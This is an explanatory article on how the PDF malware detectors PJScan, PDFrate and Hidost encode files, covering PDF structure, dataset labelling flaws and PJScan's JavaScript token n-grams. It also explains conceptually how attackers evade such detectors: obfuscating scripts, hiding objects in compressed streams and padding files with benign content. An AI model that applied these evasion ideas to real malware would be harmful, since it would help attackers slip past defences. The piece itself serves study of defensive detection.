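# How the PDF malware detectors PJScan, PDFrate and Hidost encoded documents, and which features attackers could change

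## PDF files, their exploits and learned detectors

PJScan, PDFrate and Hidost are programs that estimate whether a PDF file is malicious without opening it. Academic researchers published them between 2011 and 2016, after criminals had made the Portable Document Format one of their preferred ways to deliver attacks. All three are learned detectors. The researchers gathered thousands of files, turned each one into a list of numbers, and had a standard learning algorithm fit a boundary to the lists, instead of writing rules for what a malicious file looks like.

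Each number in such a list is a *feature*, a measured property of the document. The rule that turns a document into its list is the *encoding*. PJScan encodes sequences of JavaScript symbols, PDFrate encodes counts, positions and metadata, and Hidost encodes paths through the tree of objects inside the file. All three use *static detection*, which means they judge a file without opening it in a reader program or running its code.

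### The parts of a PDF file

A PDF file describes pages that look the same on any computer. Adobe created the format in 1993 and it became an ISO standard in 2008; according to the PDF Association's *PDF 1.7*, that standard is technically identical to Adobe's own manual. Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, the doctoral thesis that brings together his work on PJScan and Hidost, divides a file into four parts:

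- The **header** is a first line with the version of the format, such as `%PDF-1.7`.
- The **body** holds the objects that make up the document.
- The **cross-reference table** gives the position of each numbered object, in bytes from the start of the file.
- The **trailer**, at the end, points to the table and to a few special objects.

A reader program checks the header, jumps to the trailer, and from there finds whatever it needs through the table. The order of the objects in the file therefore need not match the order of the pages. Here is a complete small file, which shows a black square on one page and greets whoever opens it:

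```
%PDF-1.7
1 0 obj
<< /Type /Catalog
   /Pages 2 0 R
   /OpenAction << /S /JavaScript /JS (app.alert("Hello!");) >>
>>
endobj
2 0 obj
<< /Kids [3 0 R] /Type /Pages /Count 1 >>
endobj
3 0 obj
<< /Parent 2 0 R /Type /Page /MediaBox [0 0 612 792]
   /Resources << >> /Contents 4 0 R >>
endobj
4 0 obj
<< /Length 16 >>
stream
0 0 100 100 re f
endstream
endobj
5 0 obj
<< /Title (Example) /Producer (Text editor) >>
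endobj
xref
0 6
0000000000 65535 f 
0000000009 00000 n 
0000000124 00000 n 
0000000181 00000 n 
0000000288 00000 n 
0000000354 00000 n 
trailer
<< /Size 6 /Root 1 0 R /Info 5 0 R >>
startxref
416
%%EOF
```

The number 416 near the end is the position of the word `xref`. The line `0000000009 00000 n` means that object 1 begins nine bytes into the file, just after the header. The file is 611 bytes long if each line ending takes one byte, except in the table's entries, where it takes two.

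The format has nine types of object:

| Type | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | `true` or `false` | none |
| Number | an integer or a decimal | `612` |
| String | text in parentheses, or hexadecimal digits in angle brackets | `(Example)` |
| Name | a slash and an identifier | `/Catalog` |
| Null | `null` | none |
| Array | objects in square brackets | `[0 0 612 792]` |
| Dictionary | pairs of name and value between `<<` and `>>` | the contents of object 5 |
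| Stream | a dictionary, then bytes between `stream` and `endstream` | the contents of object 4 |
| Indirect object | any of the above, with a number, between `obj` and `endobj` | objects 1 to 5 |

Other objects can refer to an indirect object by its number. In `2 0 R`, the 2 is the object's number, the 0 is its generation (a kind of version number) and the R marks an indirect reference. Object 1 uses this reference to point to the list of pages.

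Streams hold bulky material such as images and drawing instructions. The dictionary in front of a stream's bytes must give their length, and it names any compression or other encoding that a program has to undo before using them. Stevens (2008) points out in *PDF Stream Objects* that the same bytes can be written in a practically unlimited number of ways.

Since PDF version 1.5, a stream can also contain other objects. These *object streams* save space because a program can compress many small dictionaries together. Adobe's manual, in the copy that VeryPDF hosts, specifies that objects stored this way lose their `obj` and `endobj` keywords. References to them look the same as before. *Object and Cross-Reference Streams*, from the documentation of the software library qpdf, notes that the standard calls them "compressed objects" even when the stream containing them is not compressed.

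Object 1 is the *Catalog*, the root of the document, and the trailer's `/Root` entry leads to it. Starting there and following every reference turns the example into a tree:

```
Catalog (object 1)
├─ /Type ──────── /Catalog
├─ /Pages ─────── object 2
│   ├─ /Type ──── /Pages
│   ├─ /Kids ──── array
│   │   └─ object 3
│   │       ├─ /Type ────── /Page
│   │       ├─ /Parent ──── (back to object 2)
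│   │       ├─ /MediaBox ── [0 0 612 792]
│   │       ├─ /Resources ─ empty dictionary
│   │       └─ /Contents ── object 4, a stream
│   │           └─ /Length ─ 16
│   └─ /Count ─── 1
└─ /OpenAction ── dictionary
    ├─ /S ─────── /JavaScript
    └─ /JS ────── (app.alert("Hello!");)
```

Strictly speaking this is a graph with loops, since the page points back to its parent, and a program that wants a tree has to cut the loops somewhere. Object 5 is missing from the drawing. It is the metadata dictionary, with optional entries for title, author, the producing software and so on, and, as O'Reilly's *Metadata* explains, it hangs from the trailer and not from the Catalog. A program that walks the tree from the Catalog never reaches it. (The Catalog can have a `/Metadata` entry of its own, which is a separate thing.)

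### Why the exploits used JavaScript

The `/OpenAction` entry specifies an action that the reader program performs as soon as the file opens, in this case running a script. PDF supports JavaScript for legitimate uses, such as checking the entries in a form. But reader programs are large and buggy, and an attacker can use a script that runs automatically to exploit those bugs.

An *exploit* is input that uses a programming error to make software do something its makers never intended. *Combining Static and Dynamic Analysis for the Detection of Malicious Documents* describes how a script in a PDF exploit triggers the error, often by calling the faulty function directly, and then helps to steer the program into *shellcode*, the machine instructions that carry out the attack. A common way to steer it there was heap spraying, in which the script fills much of the program's memory with copies of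 the shellcode so that a misdirected jump has a good chance of landing on one.

The first critical vulnerability in Adobe Reader came to light in 2008, and researchers found more than 50 in the three years to 2010. Šrndić groups them by how much they depend on JavaScript. The largest group consists of bugs in Adobe's own JavaScript functions. Another consists of bugs in unrelated features, such as the decoder for JBIG2 images, but attackers typically still needed a script to arrange memory. Only the smallest group, which includes a flaw in the handling of embedded TrueType fonts, involved no JavaScript. In figures he cites, PDF files accounted for 49% of remote exploitation by 2009, more than any other technique.

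Of 197 malicious PDFs that Tzermias and colleagues gathered, 15 exploited no programming error and instead used built-in features that could start an embedded program or open an outside address. A detector that looks only at scripts can miss such files.

### Signatures, sandboxes and the room between them

Antivirus products of the time relied mostly on *signatures*, patterns taken from known malicious files, and on hand-written rules. Both fail when an attacker rewrites the same attack in another form, and PDF allows many such forms. Tzermias and colleagues submitted their 197 files to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines. About half of the files got past at least half of the 41 engines, and 24 files triggered a fifth of the engines or fewer. When the researchers disguised nine sample exploits further, at most ten engines caught each of the most heavily disguised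 versions. The installed products could probably detect more, because VirusTotal ran command-line versions that only scanned the file.

The alternative was to open the file, or run its scripts, in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where a program could watch for an attack. MDScan, built by Tzermias and colleagues, ran each file's scripts in an imitation of Adobe's JavaScript environment and caught 176 of the 197. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, their 2013 paper on the forerunner of Hidost, Šrndić and Laskov report that MDScan raised no false alarms. They also report that sandboxes that run only the scripts take hundreds of milliseconds per file, and that a system that watches memory while the document opens takes seconds. A mail gateway handling a company's attachments cannot easily wait that long. An exploit written for one release of Adobe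 Reader may also do nothing in a sandbox that imitates another.

Static detection gives up some certainty for speed. It can process files as fast as a network delivers them, but it cannot examine code that a file fetches from elsewhere after it opens. A learned static detector may also recognise an attack for which nobody has yet written a signature.

The first attempts at learned detection, in 2007 and 2008, used *byte n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. The three bytes `/JS` contain the 2-grams `/J` and `JS`. A program counts every run in a file and compares the result with the counts for known malicious and ordinary files. This method is easy to build because it ignores the file format, but for the same reason it works poorly on PDF. Compression changes nearly all the bytes, so the same script can produce entirely different n-grams from file to file. Šrndić adds that these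 detectors were tested on little malicious data, consisting of some files the researchers had generated themselves and fewer than 300 from an outdated archive.

### How a program learns from files

A toy encoding might have three features: the number of indirect objects, the number of times `/JS` occurs, and the number of characters in the title. It turns the example file into the *feature vector* (5, 1, 7), a point in three-dimensional space. Real encodings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The classifier receives no information about anything the encoding leaves out, such as the black square.

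A **decision tree** classifies a file by a series of tests on single features. One tree might first check whether `/JS` occurs, and call the file benign if it does not. If `/JS` does occur, the tree checks whether the title is empty and, if it is, calls the file malicious. The example file has a title, so it passes. The learning algorithm chooses the tests by looking for those that best separate the labelled files. Šrndić and Laskov note that security administrators like decision trees because the reason for each verdict is clear.

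A single decision tree can learn patterns that occur only by chance in its training files. A **random forest** combines the votes of many trees, each trained on a random subset of the files and features. The share of trees that vote "malicious" also serves as a score.

A **support vector machine** (SVM) draws a boundary between two classes so that the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. In a **linear SVM** the boundary is flat. Each feature gets a weight, and the score is

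y(x) = w·x − ρ,

where w is the list of weights, x the feature vector and ρ a threshold; a score above zero means malicious. Suppose the weights are −0.1, 1.5 and −0.2, and the threshold is 0. The example file scores −0.5 + 1.5 − 1.4 = −0.4, so it counts as benign. Without its title it would score 1.0 and count as malicious, although it would do exactly the same thing when opened.

An **RBF SVM** allows a curved boundary. It compares a new file with selected training examples, the support vectors, and adds up the comparisons, with malicious examples pushing the score up and benign ones pushing it down. RBF stands for radial basis function, the measure of likeness it uses:

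k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²).

Two identical vectors have likeness 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The researcher chooses γ, which sets how fast the value falls. With γ = 0.01, the example file and its untitled twin, which are a distance of 7 apart, have likeness 0.61.

A **one-class SVM** needs training examples from only one class. The version Šrndić describes finds a sphere with centre c and radius R that leaves out at most a chosen share ν of the training points. A new file belongs to the class if it lies within R of c. A kernel such as the RBF allows boundaries of other shapes. The method is usually trained on normal examples and flags everything else, but PJScan is trained on malicious files, so it treats anything outside the sphere as benign.

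### Counting errors

A detector makes an error when it misses a malicious file or flags a benign one. The *true positive rate* is the fraction of malicious files it catches, and the *false positive rate* is the fraction of benign files it flags.

In one test Šrndić and Laskov had an RBF SVM classify every file in a collection, using models that had not trained on the file in question. It caught 38,163 malicious files and missed 44, so the true positive rate was 38,163 / 38,207, or 99.885%. It flagged 10 benign files and passed 90,824, so the false positive rate was 10 / 90,834, or about 0.011%. (The introduction to their paper prints 0.0001%, apparently the fraction with a percent sign attached.)

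A detector needs a very low false positive rate because most documents are harmless. Suppose a gateway receives a million PDF files, 1,000 of them malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 950 malicious files and raises 999 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. Most classifiers produce a score, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

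### Reading bytes and parsing objects

Two detectors can get different counts for the same feature because they extract it differently. PDFrate and Malware Slayer, another detector from 2012, search the file's raw bytes for text such as `/JS`. PJScan and Hidost *parse* the file, which means they decode its streams, follow its references and rebuild its objects as a reader program would.

In the example file, both methods find one `/JS`. If a program moves the Catalog into a compressed object stream, the document behaves as before and a parser still finds the script, but a search of the raw bytes finds nothing. A byte search may also count the same script several times, because PDF lets software save changes by adding to the end of a file, which can leave old versions of an object in place.

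Parsing takes more effort, and its usefulness depends on how closely the parser matches the victim's PDF reader. Adobe Reader ignores stray characters before the header and can open files that lack a trailer or a cross-reference table. A parser that strictly follows the standard may reject such files, which leaves the detector with no features.

### Incidental, attacker-controllable and conserved features

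A learning algorithm uses any feature that separates its training examples, whether the link is causal or coincidental. If a researcher collects a thousand PDF files that show a pop-up, and most of them come from one tool that never writes a title, a classifier trained to recognise them will learn to treat a missing title as a sign of a pop-up. The missing title is an *incidental feature*, a property common in the files collected but unnecessary for what they do. Similarly, Šrndić and Laskov report that the malicious files in their data seldom contained metadata, which they attribute to attackers keeping files small.

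An *attacker-controllable feature* is one whose value the file's author can change while the file's function stays intact. The title's length is an example, because the greeting appears whether the title has no characters or seventy. A missing title fits both terms, although the other term concerns why a feature is common in the collection rather than who can set it.

A *conserved feature* is one that nobody can remove without breaking the file's function. The greeting appears only if the reader program finds a script, and the standard requires a JavaScript action to hold its code under the key `/JS`, so removing that key also removes the greeting. `/OpenAction` is not conserved, because the format has other ways to start a script when a file opens.

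Whether a feature is conserved depends on the file, the detector's encoding and the function the attacker needs to preserve. For the greeting, the presence of `/JS` in the parsed tree is conserved, but an object stream can reduce the number of times those three characters occur in the raw bytes to zero. An attack through a faulty font doesn't need `/JS`.

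## The files collected in 2010 to 2012 for training and testing

Researchers trained PJScan, PDFrate and SL2013 (a later name for Hidost's 2013 forerunner) on files gathered mostly between late 2010 and late 2012. The malicious files came largely from VirusTotal, where users upload files they find suspicious, and from Contagio, a blog that publishes malware samples for research. The benign files came from VirusTotal, Contagio, a university network and Google searches.

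| Collection | Malicious | Benign | What made a file malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJScan: three VirusTotal snapshots | 25,691 | 40,251 | At least one of 42 scanners flagged it |
| PDFrate, training: Contagio | 5,000 | 5,000 | The archive listed it as malicious |
| PDFrate, testing: university network | 297 | 99,703 | Five scanners and manual checks |
| SL2013: VirusTotal, March 2012 | 38,207 | 79,200 | At least five scanners flagged it |
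| SL2013: VirusTotal, May to June 2012 | 11,409 | none | At least five scanners flagged it |
| SL2013: VirusTotal, July to October 2012 | 32,526 | 407,037 | At least five scanners flagged it |
| SL2013: Google searches | none | 90,384 | Does not apply |

### How the researchers labelled the files

Laskov and Šrndić (2011), in *Static Detection of Malicious JavaScript-Bearing PDF Documents*, the paper that introduced PJScan, describe downloading every PDF file that VirusTotal held on 3 November 2010, 19 January 2011 and 17 February 2011. VirusTotal kept files for only 30 days, so the snapshots had at most 200 files in common. Together they came to 65,942 files. If a single scanner flagged a file, it went into the "detected" set, and if none did, it went into the "undetected" set. (The introduction to the PJScan chapter in Šrndić's thesis mentions five scanners, but its account of the data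 agrees with the 2011 paper.)

Under this rule, one scanner's false alarm puts a harmless document among the malicious training examples, and an attack that every scanner misses ends up among the benign files. Laskov and Šrndić checked the undetected files by hand and found 52 malicious ones among the 960 that contained JavaScript, about one in twenty.

Smutz and Stavrou trained PDFrate on 10,000 documents from the Contagio archive, as described in their 2012 paper, *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*. They labeled the files mostly by the archive's own division into email attachments from targeted attacks, web exploits and non-malicious files. Of the 5,000 malicious files, 198 were *targeted* (prepared for particular victims) and 4,802 were *opportunistic* (aimed at anyone who opened them). A file counted as malicious only if it exploited a software bug and ran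 malicious code. Documents that merely linked to a harmful website or tried to persuade the reader to wire money counted as benign.

To test the detector, Smutz and Stavrou captured PDF files from the web and email traffic of a large university, most of them over about six days. To label the files, they ran five common virus scanners and repeated the scans until new signatures stopped adding detections, about ten days after the capture ended. Twelve files were flagged by only one scanner, so they scanned these further and examined them by hand. Two turned out to be harmless. Twelve files are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests that PJScan's one-scanner rule labeled some benign files malicious. The final set held 100,000 files, including 286 malicious files from the capture and 11 targeted ones seen on the same network over some 18 months.

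Šrndić and Laskov were stricter with the 658,763 files they collected for SL2013. A VirusTotal file was malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and benign if none did. They threw away every file with one to four detections, because they had found the labels of such files unreliable. Their Google files came from 1,000 searches for PDF documents without any keywords, covering the period from February 2007 to July 2012, and counted as benign because of where they came from. (The paper gives 90,384 Google files in its description of the data and 90,834 in its results. The smaller number fits the total.)

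### Bare malicious files and full benign ones

The detected files in PJScan's data averaged 0.106 MB and the undetected ones 1.39 MB, about thirteen times as much. Laskov and Šrndić opened some of the malicious files and found little meaningful content. JavaScript occurred in 59.5% of the detected files and 2.4% of the undetected ones. Among the detected files, the share varied widely by snapshot, at 87% in November, 17% in January and 65% in February, so a detector would have learned from rather different data depending on which month's malware it was trained on.

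The benign files that contained JavaScript had an average of 241 separate scripts each, compared with 7 in the malicious files. Most of the benign scripts were one-line commands that set a page number and a zoom level.

SL2013's collection shows the same contrast. Dividing total size by file count gives an average of roughly 40 kB for malicious files from March 2012 and 0.8 to 1 MB for benign files. *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* (2023) reports that the object trees of 7,396 benign files from Contagio had about 206 nodes on average, while those of 10,814 malicious files had about 26. The average depths were 4.3 and 4.0, so the malicious trees were much narrower but only slightly shallower.

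Smutz and Stavrou describe many malicious files as "truly Spartan", with no optional metadata and no structure beyond what the attack used. But they also found malicious files with a lot of ordinary content, which suggested that the attacker had started from an existing document or had added material to avoid detection. The way an attack reaches its victim probably explains much of this difference. A PDF that a hostile web page opens in the background needs no readable text, whereas an email attachment has to look like something the recipient expected. At least 4,802 of PDFrate's 5,000 malicious training files were opportunistic, nearly all of them web exploits, so they may be barer than the malicious files in an organisation's mail.

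A detector could use just one of these differences, flagging every file that contains JavaScript as malicious without examining what the scripts do. On PJScan's collection, it would catch 59.5% of the detected files and flag 2.4% of the undetected ones, and 94% of the files it flagged would carry the "detected" label. At the same two rates in the university capture, where only about 0.3% of the files were malicious, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms while catching about 180 attacks.

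A classifier can also learn from missing content. A decision tree trained on Contagio might learn that files with fewer than 60 nodes are usually malicious, and would then count this against any short document. The greeting file from the previous section would resemble the malicious class in size, script and number of objects. The lack of content is an incidental feature, because the exploits did not need a short document, and an attacker can change it by adding pages and images without touching the exploit.

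### Classes from different sources

If the malicious and benign files come from different sources, any difference between the sources also distinguishes the classes. Such differences can include the software that produced the files, their language and their age. In SL2013's main experiment, the malicious files came from 18 days of uploads in March 2012, while the Google files spanned more than five years. Contagio's *16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files for signature testing and research* (2013), which describes a later release of the archive, gives only "various open sources" as the origin of its clean documents.

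Šrndić and Laskov had two benign sets, so they could test how much this mattered. The RBF SVM test described in the previous section used the benign Google files. They repeated it with benign files from VirusTotal, which was also the source of the malicious files, collected over the same 18 days. The second test was also harder because people tend to upload files that already look suspicious.

| Benign set | False positives | False positive rate | Malicious files missed |
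|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 of 90,834 | 0.011% | 44 of 38,207 |
| VirusTotal | 27 of 79,200 | 0.034% | 44 of 38,207 |

The false positive rate tripled but remained very low, so SL2013's accuracy cannot have depended mainly on telling Google files from VirusTotal files. However, the researchers trained a new model for each benign set, so the result shows only that a model can separate the classes without using differences between the sources. The model trained on Google files may still have used those differences.

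PDFrate's training data has had no such test, but in 2023 Liu, Joyce and colleagues audited Contagio, the archive it drew on, and a newer collection from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Liu and Nicholas report in *PdfRep* that both collections differed markedly from PDF malware on VirusTotal and from the benign PDFs in Govdocs, a public collection of files from US government websites. They concluded that neither was representative enough and proposed their own dataset.

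Contagio also seems to be easy to classify. *PDF Malware Detection based on Stacking Learning* (Issakhani, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of 99.89% on it. The same method reached 98.69% on a set built from files that a clustering program had grouped with the wrong class, so its error rate was about twelve times as high. The second set was meant to be hard, and the comparison doesn't show which of the two is closer to the files a mail gateway receives.

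Scores on Contagio are not strictly comparable with each other either. *Detecting malicious PDF using CNN* (2020) notes that each study used a slightly different number of Contagio files and that none published a list of those it used.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF detectors, reports that almost all of them achieved very high accuracy with few false positives, whatever type of feature they used. This would be expected if the malicious and benign files in the collections differed in size, scripts, metadata and tree shape all at once, because nearly any encoding captures some of those differences. The high accuracy could also mean that malicious PDFs of the period were easy to recognise, which SL2013's result on VirusTotal files supports. Both explanations can be true, because attackers habitually made bare files and the collections contained them.

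Researchers still draw the two classes from different sources. *PDFInspect* (2026) describes 262,113 files, with the malicious ones taken from malware repositories and the benign ones from sources such as government publications, academic papers and e-books. *PDFInspect* reports that removing exact duplicates and checking the labels with several antivirus engines kept the classifier from learning formatting artifacts. Neither step addresses the difference in sources, so it is hard to see how they could have done this.

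### Near-duplicates on both sides of a random split

Researchers usually test a detector on a fixed collection by *cross-validation*. They divide the files at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. The training data never includes the test files themselves, but it may include near-copies of them. Attackers often generated many files with one tool, so a detector can recognise a file because it was trained on others from the same tool.

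Smutz and Stavrou measured how common such families were, treating files as one variant if all five scanners gave them the same names. The 4,802 opportunistic training files made up 812 variants, or about six files each, while the 198 targeted files made up 186. If a variant has only two files, there is a 90% chance in ten-part cross-validation that the detector is tested on one after training on the other. With six files, it has almost certainly trained on at least one other file from the same variant. Scanner names are a rough guide, since one generic name can cover different kinds of files, so these figures may overstate the problem. The university capture was a better test of new attacks, because only 6 of the 31 variants among its 286 opportunistic files also occurred in the training set.

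The capture also contained two pairs of targeted files that shared a variant. Smutz and Stavrou concluded from their structure and metadata that the files in each pair came from the same document template. One pair came from a single group of attackers, but the files in the other came from different attackers and carried different malware. A detector that had learned a pair's template would have caught both files for reasons unrelated to the exploit.

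In the November snapshot, 6,626 detected files with JavaScript produced only 538 distinct sets of *token sequences*, the lists of symbols that PJScan derives from scripts. Laskov and Šrndić therefore split the detected files into two halves with equally many distinct token sequences, though not equally many files. They trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped them. Their short description implies that files with identical sequences stayed together, but two scripts that differed by a few symbols could still end up in different halves.

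SL2013's weekly tests show how much near-copies in the training data can matter. In the first week of October 2012, VirusTotal received 1,842 malicious files that differed in their bytes but had exactly the same structural paths, so SL2013 encoded them all as a single point. The detector classified that point as benign and missed every file. Once its training data included some of these files, it classified them correctly in the following weeks. A random split of the whole period would have put some of these files in both the training and test sets and hidden the failure, even with exact duplicates removed.

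Researchers still find near-duplicates in other malware collections. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of datasets that represent programs as images, describes a malware family whose 142 images are all near-duplicates.

### Hard cases that the labels left out

SL2013's five-scanner rule gave cleaner labels than PJScan's rule, but it also made the test easier. Before training and testing, Šrndić and Laskov discarded attacks that only three scanners detected, for example, although a learned detector should catch the attacks that signatures often miss. Their detection rate of 99.885% therefore applies to malware that at least five antivirus products already detected. The rule also removed harmless files that had set off one or two scanners, and these might have caused false alarms.

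Under Šrndić and Laskov's rule, an attack that no scanner recognised stayed in the collection as a benign file. They mention about 20 such files related to the October batch, with nearly the same structure as thousands of files labelled malicious. If the retrained detector flagged one of the 20, the evaluation would record a false positive.

Because the rule defined a benign file as one that no scanner had flagged, the antivirus products could not have any false positives. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledge that they therefore could not compare false positive rates fairly.

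## PJScan in 2011: sequences of JavaScript tokens

PJScan classifies a PDF file using only its JavaScript. Laskov and Šrndić, then at the University of Tübingen, built it on the hypothesis that malicious scripts differ from ordinary ones in their *lexical* properties, meaning the kinds and order of symbols they contain. According to Šrndić, PJScan finds the scripts in a file, turns each one into a list of symbols, records which short runs of symbols occur, and measures how far the result is from a model of malicious files. If PJScan finds no script, it stops.

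### Finding the scripts

PJScan reads files with Poppler, an open-source library for displaying PDF documents, which decodes compressed object streams and copes with many irregular files. Starting at the Catalog, PJScan looks for *action dictionaries*, the structures that make a reader program do something. It checks the places where the PDF standard allows an action to hold a script:

- the Catalog's `/OpenAction` entry, which the greeting file uses;
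- the Catalog's `/AA` entry, for additional actions;
- the document's name tree, an index in which an entry called `JavaScript` lists further scripts that run on opening;
- the outline, which readers show as bookmarks;
- pages, forms and file attachments.

Each action dictionary gives its type under the key `/S`. The standard defines 18 types, two of which can hold JavaScript under `/JS`. A `/JavaScript` action must have code there, and a `/Rendition` action, which controls multimedia, may have it. PJScan reads the value of `/JS`, follows the reference if the code is in another object, and decompresses it if necessary.

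PJScan is fast because it skips fonts, images and all other objects that don't contain JavaScript. One process took 31 milliseconds per file on average, mostly to find the scripts. In 2017, Šrndić still described it as the fastest published detector of malicious PDFs.

PJScan does not extract scripts stored anywhere else. Laskov and Šrndić learned after publication that JavaScript can also be stored in forms that the published program does not check, those in Adobe's XML Forms Architecture, a separate specification that the PDF standard refers to.

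### From text to tokens

An interpreter first splits a program's text into *tokens*, the smallest meaningful symbols of the language. PJScan contains a copy of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript interpreter, that Laskov and Šrndić modified to stop after this step, so it never runs the code. SpiderMonkey represents each token as an integer from −1 (an error) to 85. For example, a name is 29, an opening parenthesis 27, a quoted string 31, a closing parenthesis 28 and a semicolon 2.

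The script in the greeting file is

```
app.alert("Hello!");
```

and it becomes seven tokens:

```
NAME  .  NAME  (  STR  )  ;
```

The tokens do not record which function the script calls or what the message says, so any other call with the same structure gives the same seven tokens. Šrndić calls this *identifier erasure*. To disguise their scripts, malware authors commonly gave variables random names that changed from file to file. This defeats signatures that look for particular text, but it does not change the tokens. Another disguise was to split a telling word into quoted pieces joined with plus signs. This does change the tokens, but PJScan can record the resulting pattern of text, plus sign and text.

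The VirusTotal files contained 35,990 distinct scripts but only 6,419 distinct token sequences, counting each snapshot separately. Converting the scripts to tokens therefore removed much of the variety in their text, in both benign and malicious files.

Erasure also hides details that might reveal an attack, so Laskov and Šrndić defined nine extra tokens and tested PJScan with and without them. Five mark the length of a quoted text: under 10 characters, under 100, under 1,000, under 10,000, or longer. Very long texts often held encoded attack code. The other four mark calls to `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code, `setTimeOut`, which does the same after a delay, and `unescape` and `fromCharCode`, which turn encoded characters back into text.

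### Runs of four tokens

To turn the tokens into numbers, PJScan counts *token n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens, with n set to 4. Suppose the greeting file showed two messages:

```
app.alert("Hello!"); app.alert("Bye!");
```

This line has 14 tokens and therefore 11 runs of four, but only seven different ones. (The count leaves out the token for the end of the script, as Šrndić's own worked example does.)

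| 4-gram | Count | Set to 0 or 1 | Scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `NAME . NAME (` | 2 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `. NAME ( STR` | 2 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `NAME ( STR )` | 2 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `( STR ) ;` | 2 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `STR ) ; NAME` | 1 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `) ; NAME .` | 1 | 1 | 0.378 |
| `; NAME . NAME` | 1 | 1 | 0.378 |

Every possible 4-gram has its own position in the feature vector. PJScan finds the position by writing the four token numbers side by side, eight bits each, and reading the result as one 32-bit number. For `NAME ( STR )` this gives

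29 · 2²⁴ + 27 · 2¹⁶ + 31 · 2⁸ + 28 = 488,316,700.

The vector thus has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) positions, nearly all of them zero. The 87 native tokens would need only 87⁴ (about 57 million) positions, but the eight-bit scheme is faster to compute.

If a file has several scripts, PJScan adds up their counts. It then replaces every count above zero with 1 and scales the vector to length 1, so a file with m different 4-grams has the value 1/√m in m positions and zero everywhere else. In the example, m is 7 and each nonzero value is about 0.378.

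Replacing the counts with ones has a large effect on benign files, with their hundreds of one-line scripts. Šrndić gives this one as typical:

```
this.zoom=100;this.pagenum=39
```

It has six different 4-grams. A file with 241 scripts of this form has the same vector as a file with one, because the vector does not count repetitions. Scaling makes short and long scripts comparable. Without it, a long program would lie far from a short one simply because it has more entries.

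### A model of malicious files only

Laskov and Šrndić trained their one-class SVM on malicious files alone, so a file outside the learned sphere counts as benign. They did this because benign PDF files with scripts were scarce. Their collection had 15,279 detected files with JavaScript and only 960 undetected ones.

They had to choose the length of the n-grams and ν, the share of training files that the sphere may leave outside. After trying combinations, they settled on n-grams of four tokens and ν = 0.15. A tighter sphere lets in fewer benign files but also excludes more malicious ones.

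With ν set to 0.15, PJScan should detect around 85% of new files that resemble the training files. This rate largely reflects the researchers' choice of how to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

### Results on the VirusTotal files

Šrndić reports separate results for known attacks (files with scripts that at least one VirusTotal scanner had flagged) and unknown attacks (the 52 that every scanner had missed). For comparison, the researchers submitted the same files to Wepawet, a web service that ran scripts in a sandbox.

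| | PJScan | PJScan with the nine extra tokens | Wepawet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks caught | 84.80% | 85.17% | 63.60% |
| Unknown attacks caught | 71.15% | 71.15% | 90.38% |
| False positives among benign files with scripts | 16.35% | 17.35% | 0% |
| False positives among all benign files | 0.3694% | 0.3918% | 0% |

The percentages for attacks cover only files with JavaScript. About 40% of the detected files had none, so catching 85% of the rest means catching roughly 13,000 of all 25,691 detected files, or about half.

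PJScan's two false positive rates come from the same errors, about 148 benign files that it wrongly flagged. That is one in six of the 908 benign files that contained scripts, a rate the researchers call "painful". It is 0.37% of all 40,199 benign files in the collection, or 1.7 false alarms a day over the three months the data covers. The smaller rate applies to a mail gateway whose traffic looks like VirusTotal's. It would be too low for an office that mostly exchanges interactive forms, because a much larger share of its benign files would contain scripts.

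Wepawet did better than PJScan on unknown attacks and raised no false alarms, as one might hope from a system that runs the code. Its poor results on known attacks surprised Laskov and Šrndić, who suspected that it had trouble extracting the scripts. Wepawet caught about 41% of the known attacks with scripts from November 2010 and about 85% of those from February 2011. PJScan did far better than Wepawet on the November files and about as well on the February files.

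The nine extra tokens did not help overall. Known detections rose by less than half a percentage point, unknown detections did not change, and false positives among files with scripts rose by one percentage point.

### What the model learned

The centre of the sphere has a weight for every 4-gram that occurred in the training files, so anyone can read off what the model treats as typical. In one of the trained models Šrndić lists 4,055 ranked 4-grams, and these are the top five:

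| Rank | 4-gram | Weight | What such code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `NAME . NAME (` | 0.05285 | Calls a function that belongs to an object |
| 2 | `NAME = STR ;` | 0.05106 | Stores a text in a variable |
| 3 | `NAME ( NAME )` | 0.05092 | Calls a function on a variable |
| 4 | `( NAME ) ;` | 0.04574 | Ends such a call |
| 5 | `; VAR NAME =` | 0.04314 | Declares a variable |

Nothing in this table is suspicious. Most of these 4-grams would appear in a beginner's first JavaScript program, and the greeting contains both the top-ranked one and the seventh, `NAME ( STR )`. The lowest-ranked 4-grams are odd combinations such as `TRUE } ; IF`, which has a weight of about 0.00002.

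The model could separate the classes anyway because benign PDF scripts were hardly programs. The zoom command above contains none of the seven highest-ranked 4-grams, and the benign file furthest from the centre contained only `print(true)`. Malicious scripts had to declare variables, build long strings and call functions, so they looked like ordinary software. PJScan mostly detected whether a PDF contained a real program, which was a good sign of an attack in 2010 and 2011.

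A benign document with a real program in it will therefore look malicious. Šrndić compares the most typical malicious file that PJScan caught with the benign file it most confidently misclassified. Five of the malicious file's seven strongest 4-grams also appear in the benign file, and they count for more there because that file has fewer different 4-grams. Each 4-gram contributes its weight in the centre multiplied by 1/√m, where m is the number of different 4-grams in the file. The published contributions of `NAME . NAME (` are 0.00456 in the malicious file and 0.00554 in the benign one, which implies that the malicious file had about 134 different 4-grams and the benign file about 91.

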